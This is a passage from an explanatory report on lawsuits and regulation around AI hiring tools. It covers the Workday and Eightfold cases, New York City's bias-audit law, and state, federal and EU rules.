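Workday mainly argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people who joined the case. The three disputed features are Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which grades applications against a vacancy; and Fetch, which suggests past applicants. Workday says the features came from two companies that trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. It also says recruiters made the decisions, so a court would have to look at each job separately to see whether the employer had delegated any of them.

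The filing also contains the only count of employers that used the tools. Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. By that count, fewer than one in five had enabled one. This undermines the common assumption that AI assesses every application made through Workday, and it is a good reason to doubt that everyone who joined the case belongs in it.

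It is much weaker evidence that the features do no harm. Suppose that an older applicant has a 4% chance of an interview at employers without the AI and a 2% chance at employers with it. If she sends ten applications to each group, she has a 66% chance of getting no interviews from the first and an 82% chance of getting none from the second. Most people in her position would report no interviews from either group, although the tool had halved their chances. To detect the difference, a researcher would need the scores and ages of many applicants for the same jobs.

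The plaintiffs lack those data. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records they obtained do not include it, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation years as a stand-in for age.

The magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that the plaintiffs may not see Workday's own tests for bias. Attorney-client privilege protects the tests because Workday's lawyers selected the data and the purpose was legal advice. The judge also found that Workday did not waive the privilege by publishing a fact sheet that mentions the testing. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias and withhold the results from people who sue it. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend for this reason that companies run such tests under their lawyers' direction.

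The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's federal reports on its own workforce, because Workday hires with the same tools it sells. These reports count staff by race and sex, not age, so they will not resolve the age claims. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, nobody outside the company has been able to measure whether its software scores older people lower.

### Kistler v. Eightfold: the score as a consumer report

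The jobseekers who filed *Kistler v. Eightfold* in California in January 2026 do not need to prove discrimination. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that their complaint accuses Eightfold of profiling and scoring applicants without adequate disclosure, which they say breaks the law on consumer reports.

The relevant federal statute is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It is best known for regulating credit bureaus, but it also covers reports that employers use in hiring. Roughly, a consumer report is information about somebody's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a company gathers or evaluates and then supplies to others who use it to make decisions about that person. If a hiring score met this definition, an employer that wanted to use one for a payroll vacancy would have to follow rules that already apply to background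 checks:

1. The employer tells each applicant, in a separate document, that it may obtain a report, and gets written permission.
2. Before it rejects someone because of the report, it sends that person a copy and a summary of their rights.
3. The vendor takes reasonable steps to make the report accurate, shows people their files on request and investigates entries that they dispute.

A court can award each person $100 to $1,000 for a wilful breach, even without proof of loss. For 10,000 applicants, that would total $1 million to $10 million.

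The case against Eightfold depends on whether the company acts like a credit bureau or only supplies software for handling applications. The plaintiffs' position is stronger if Eightfold gathers information from outside the application, or uses what it learns from one employer's applicants to judge another's. They allege that it draws on outside sources, while Eightfold has denied scraping social media. Eightfold can also argue that an employer using software to read its own applications is not ordering a report. In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance supporting the view that hiring scores can be consumer reports, but it withdrew the guidance in May 2025.

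A complete victory for the plaintiffs would give rejected applicants a copy of their score, which none of Mobley's co-plaintiffs has obtained in years of litigation. These copies would also be evidence for discrimination cases. But the victory would not make the scores fairer, because the Act regulates accuracy and disclosure rather than bias.

Employers are liable for the results of their selection methods, whoever built the software, because they cannot escape the discrimination laws by delegating. Mills concludes that both lawsuits confirm this, but they do not, because both are against vendors and neither has produced a finding of liability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) notes that there has been little litigation against employers over these tools. Experts suggest that many applicants do not know when an employer uses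 AI, and that suing over new technology is complicated.

### What New York City's audits have produced

New York City tried to make the information public without a lawsuit. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool beforehand. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes or gives them high scores. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

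For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search, as jobseekers would, for the documents that New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The employers without audit reports did not necessarily break the law, since some did not use such tools and others could decide that theirs fell outside it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a person. An employer whose software only ranks applicants can therefore argue that people make the decisions.

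Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But an employer with a bad result has good reasons to drop the tool or to conclude that the law does not cover it, so the published results are probably better than average.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline about automated hiring tools, three-quarters of their test calls did not reach the right department. Mills reports that the department has agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

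Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so 30 days at the maximum rate would cost $44,000. But an employer that expects the city to miss 16 out of 17 violations has little reason to fear these penalties.

Even perfect compliance would not have helped Mobley's co-plaintiffs much, because the audits do not have to cover age or disability. They may also combine data from different jobs and employers. The Pymetrics records showed that a tool can look fair in combined figures and still fail the usual test at individual jobs.

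### State, federal and European rules

Several states now regulate automated hiring, and most build on their existing discrimination laws.

| Place | Main rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Annual audit for race and sex, published summary, notice to candidates | In force since July 2023 |
| California | Discrimination law covers automated tools; employers keep the records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
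| Illinois | No use of AI in employment decisions that has a discriminatory effect; notice of use | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim; notices to applicants | Defence removed in October 2026; notices from October 2027 |
| Colorado | Duties on developers and users of AI in important decisions | New law signed in May 2026 |
| European Union | Risk controls, documentation, logs and human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 for hiring tools |

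California's rules address the lack of records that made the Barcelona service so hard to audit. They also treat a company that recruits or screens for an employer as the employer's agent, even if it uses automated systems, which is close to Lin's reasoning. State privacy rules will add notice and access duties in January 2027, but only for businesses above a certain size.

Connecticut's law is broader than New York City's. It covers software whose score, ranking or recommendation is a "substantial factor" in a decision, that is, one that meaningfully alters the outcome. A ranking that leaves the lowest-placed applications unread would very probably qualify. The state's human rights commission may take an employer's bias testing into account, which gives employers a reason to disclose their tests, though Workday's success in keeping its own tests secret gives vendors a reason to withhold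 theirs.

Colorado has had the most trouble putting its law into effect. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state postponed the act and then replaced it before it took effect. A trade summary by Mills says the replacement also has a reasonable-care standard, but a trade summary is weak evidence of a statute's wording. Employers that prepared early for the original law may have spent money on duties that no longer exist.

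On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop using adverse impact theory to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the discrimination laws, backed Mobley in 2024 but has since deleted the AI guidance it cited in his support. The order does not change the statutes, so private plaintiffs can still bring adverse impact claims. But they must now pay for evidence that the EEOC could once have demanded, which makes the outcome of the motion to decertify more important.

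The EU's AI Act classes software for recruiting, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk, and puts most of the duties on the vendor. The vendor must manage risks, check its training data, document the system, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. For hiring tools, the vendor normally assesses its own compliance, without an outside auditor. The employer must follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee the system and tell candidates that it is in use. An employer that builds its own screening tool takes on both sets of duties.

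The EU has postponed these obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

EU data protection law already gives job applicants some protection by restricting decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. By the same logic, a hiring vendor could be responsible for a score that recruiters nearly always follow. However, the case concerned loans, and a court would have to look at how recruiters use the scores.

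### Whether the rules check early adopters or entrench them

Fixed costs favour large organisations. Suppose a bias audit costs $20,000. An employer that hires 1,000 people a year pays $20 for each hire, while one that hires four pays $5,000. A vendor can spread the cost across its customers, but this favours large vendors. One with 1,000 customers would need $20 from each, while a start-up with 20 customers would need $1,000 from each. In New York City, an employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

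A vendor's liability grows with its number of customers. If Mobley's theory succeeds, the vendor that screens for the most employers faces the largest group of plaintiffs. This is probably the strongest legal check on a dominant vendor. Its effect on smaller vendors is less clear, since Workday has been able to pay for years of litigation, while a start-up might have to settle within months. Employers may also prefer a vendor rich enough to cover their losses, especially in states such as Connecticut, where they cannot blame the software.

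The EU's postponement helps companies that are already selling. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so a later start gives vendors more time to qualify. The exemption may be less useful for agents than for older software, because vendors change agents so often. LinkedIn, for example, replaced the first version of Hiring Assistant with a broader one in about a year.

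Many employers do not know the rules exist. In February 2026, SHRM counted 19 of the most populous states with laws or regulations on AI in employment. Of the HR professionals working in those states, 57% were unaware of them, 12% knew of them and had put compliant policies in place, 12% had yet to adjust their policies, and 19% said their organisation had not addressed the matter. Some of those who were unaware may not have needed to know, since fewer than half of the organisations surveyed used AI in HR. But employers that use it without knowing the law will depend on their vendor, which has an interest in the answer, to tell them what the law requires.

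Audits of one employer at a time also don't show when many employers reject the same people. If four employers share an algorithm that rejects the same 40% of applicants, at equal rates for every race and sex, all four audits will show equal treatment. None of the state laws described here requires anyone to count the people whom every employer rejected, and no single employer could do so.

The Mobley case is unusual because it concerns applications to many employers. In 2025 Judge Lin accepted that the effect of one vendor's system on older applicants could be a common question, even if that effect varied between employers. If she breaks up the collective next year, each plaintiff will again have to argue about individual jobs, where a pattern across employers is hardest to see.

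A regulator or independent researchers could do the count if they had access to the vendor's records. At present researchers mostly depend on vendors to share records voluntarily. Pymetrics shared its records with Bommasani and colleagues, but a court has allowed Workday to keep its tests private. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial exception. It lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms, including LinkedIn, to study risks such as discrimination. Vendors such as Workday and Eightfold have no such obligation, because they sell software to employers and do not run a public platform of that size.
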